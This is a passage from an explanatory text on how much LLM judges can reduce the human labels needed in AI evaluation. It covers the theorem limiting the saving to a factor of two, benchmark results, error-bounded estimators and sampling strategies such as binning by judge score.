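The main theorem limits r² to at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's outputs, and both are right at least half the time. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem applies when each output is scored as right or wrong, the human labels cover a random sample of outputs, and the estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. The limit holds even for a judge that is 99% accurate, provided the system is at least as accurate.

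The proof compares the uncertainty about an output before and after the judge's verdict. If the system is right at rate b, the variance of its true score starts at b(1 − b). After the verdict, the output is right with some probability x, and the variance is x(1 − x). Now imagine guessing "right" with probability x. The guess would be wrong with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the remaining variance. Dorner and colleagues show by algebra that if the judge errs at least as often as the system, such guesses are wrong at least as often as the system too, at a rate of 1 − b or more. The remaining variance is then at least (1 − b)/2 on average, and as a share of the original it is at least

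[(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b)

Since b cannot exceed one, at least half of the variance remains. The remaining share is 1 − r², so r² is at most one half.

In the best case for a judge at this limit, 10 of 100 outputs are bad, and the judge fails all 10 along with 10 good ones. Every output it passes is good, but only half of those it fails are bad. The next table compares this judge with several others, all scoring a system that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly.

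| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Judge bias | r² | Worth of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a random 90% of answers | 82% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Right on 70% of questions, all of which the system also gets right | 70% | -0.10 | 0.03 | 103 |
| Right on 90%, with independent mistakes | 90% | -0.08 | 0.39 | 164 |
| Fails every wrong answer and equally many right ones | 90% | -0.10 | 0.44 | 180 |
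| Right on 95%, with independent mistakes | 95% | -0.04 | 0.61 | 253 |

The random judge has no bias and agrees with the truth 82% of the time, but it saves no human labels, because an evaluator would need as many labels to confirm that the judge is unbiased as to measure the system directly. Dorner and colleagues therefore suggest using balanced agreement, the average of the share of good outputs the judge passes and the share of bad ones it fails. The random judge scores 50% on this measure, the same as a coin toss.

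The second row is system B from the reversal example. Dorner and colleagues show that when the system is right whenever the judge is right, 100 labels can never be worth more than 112.5 labels. The last row does not meet the theorem's condition, because the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system, and the limit doubles to four. If the judge made a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the limit would be 20.

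The theorem's limit depends on how accurate the judge's verdicts are compared with how well the system does its task. It may therefore not apply to a model that writes poorly but checks well, or to a specially trained judge. Like models, untrained crowdworkers are subject to it if their verdicts are less accurate than the system's output.

### The savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues measured r² for real judges and systems and calculated the best possible saving. On MMLU, adding a judge made each human label worth less than two labels, and often much less, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. This limit of two held even in cases the theorem doesn't cover, such as GPT-4 judging the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it held when the strongest model judged the weakest.

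The MT-Bench experiment compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority choice of human experts on pairs of answers from six chatbots. With the judge's help, each human label was worth nearly two in some cases, but never more than two. A system's true score here is the share of comparisons it wins, which can easily be lower than the judge's agreement with people, so the theorem often doesn't apply, but the correlation formula still does. If a system wins half its comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, the correlation is r = 2a − 1, where a is the agreement. At 85% agreement, each human label is worth 1.96.

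A judge that gives probabilities instead of a verdict saves somewhat more. When researchers used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each MMLU answer, each human label for the stronger Claude 3.5 was still worth less than two labels without a judge, but each label for Llama 3 70B was worth slightly more than two. The researchers also tested each of the 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall could be stronger in some of them. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, a label was worth less than two in every subject. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may have higher correlations with human labels, but newer systems also make fewer mistakes, and the theorem depends only on whether the judge or the system it judges is more accurate.

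Evaluators can rearrange the formula to plan a study. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human ratings a study with a judge needs to match the precision of n* ratings without one. The minimum is n* × (1 − r²), even with unlimited judge scores. If r² is 0.7, a study that would need 200 ratings without a judge needs at least 60, or 65 if the judge scores 2,000 outputs. But when the judge is no more accurate than the system, the theorem limits r² to 0.5, so the study needs at least 100 ratings. With the worked case's r² of 0.39, it needs at least 122. Evaluators also need human ratings for a pilot study to estimate r².

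### If we know something about the judge's errors

The limit applies when evaluators know nothing about the judge's mistakes beyond what their labels show. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, study what happens when they also have bounds on its error rates. Suppose the judge passes a share g of good outputs and a share h of bad ones. Then

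judge's average = h + (g − h) × true score

If we know g and h exactly, we can solve for the true score. In the worked case g is 0.9 and h is 0.1, so a judge's average of 0.82 gives a true score of (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90 without any new labels. Shen and colleagues show that each label is then worth 1 + (N/n) × r² labels, where N is the number of outputs that only the judge scored and n is the number of labels. This value has no upper limit as N grows. With 10,000 such outputs, 100 labels would be worth about 4,000.

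But wrong error rates produce a bias that more data can't remove. If evaluators believe the judge passes 95% of good outputs when it really passes 90%, the equation gives about 85% instead of 90%. They could easily make this mistake by using error rates measured on older systems, because a judge may be more lenient with some systems than with others.

Shen and colleagues use the human labels to estimate a plausible range for each error rate, rather than a fixed value, and keep the estimate within those ranges. This makes the results more stable when labels are scarce, but adds a small bias. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with other methods, which is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. The reduction reached about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's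 confidence. The judges in the main experiments were much larger than the systems they judged, such as Llama 3.3 70B judging Alpaca 7B, so the results don't show how many labels the method would save in evaluating a leading model.

### Choosing which outputs people label

With random sampling, people spend much of their time on outputs that the judge already scores correctly, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out. Evaluators can instead focus human labelling on the outputs the judge is most likely to get wrong. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) make an output more likely to be labelled the larger the judge's expected error. To keep the estimate unbiased, a correction counts five times if the output had a one-in-five chance of being labelled, because it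 also represents similar outputs that nobody labelled.

This only helps if evaluators can predict where the judge will fail. When Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions, they needed about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision, more than a twofold saving. However, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash's verdicts in place of human labels, and the judge was a small model trained to predict those verdicts. Using the judge's uncertainty to choose which outputs to label also saved little more than labelling at the best random rate. The same was true on a question-answering test with human labels, because the judge's stated uncertainty didn't vary much.

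A simpler approach gives most of the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorted outputs into ten bins by judge score, had people label the same share of each bin, and took a weighted average of the human labels. On three collections of human preferences, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 1.07 to 1.62 times as high as sampling with them. With the bins, even the best correction of the kind described above reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because binning and correcting largely use the same information.

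Moving labels towards the bins where the judge seemed least certain was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, its effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top bin were good, so that bin got five labels instead of 25, but people approved of only 77% of those answers. Two published methods for choosing individual outputs to label did better than simple binning for only seven and four of the 19 systems.

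More accurate scores didn't always give a better ranking either. With 100 labels per system, the uneven allocation led to the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for equal shares. Methods built for ranking can be used to choose which systems to compare as well as which outputs to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that uses earlier votes to pick the next pair of models and accounts for this selection in its statistics.

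Evaluators may also want to save labels when they test the judge itself. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random samples of outputs and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label only that sample. This took 32.5% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The method assumes that a sample that is typical for comparing the judge with other models is also typical for comparing it with people. This could fail where the models share mistakes that people don't make.

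### How middling translators could still rank better ones

A judge can rank systems well and still be useless for saving human labels, so the factor-of-two limit does not contradict the earlier finding that translation models of middling quality ranked stronger systems well without reference translations.

A judge whose mistakes are independent of the systems' mistakes can rank the systems correctly if the test is long enough, as the example with the ambiguous word showed, but it may save almost no human labels. If the judge answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the system it scores answers 90% correctly, r² is only about 0.015. In that case, 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores give a less precise estimate than 102 human labels alone.

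The ranking needs no human labels because it assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the systems. It depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions where the two systems give different answers. If the judge is right on more than half of them, whichever system has the correct answer, it will rank the systems correctly given enough questions. In the reversal example, the systems differ on ten questions and the judge is wrong on all ten. Prediction-powered inference has to work in both cases, so it cannot assume that the judge's mistakes are independent of the systems.

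The two findings also use different correlations. The translation models' high correlations with human ratings compared the average scores of whole systems, while the r in the formula compares scores for single outputs of one system. Because averaging removes most of the random error, the first can be high even when the second is low. If a judge's correlation with people is 0.4 on single translations, 100 human ratings are worth only 119. (The factor-of-two theorem doesn't strictly apply to ratings on a scale, but the formula does.)

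A team that only wants to know which of two systems is better can use human labels to estimate the difference between them directly, which cancels any bias the judge has towards both. Dorner and colleagues derive the best weights for this. But the weights change from pair to pair, so a system can get a different score in each comparison, and the results may not form a consistent ranking.
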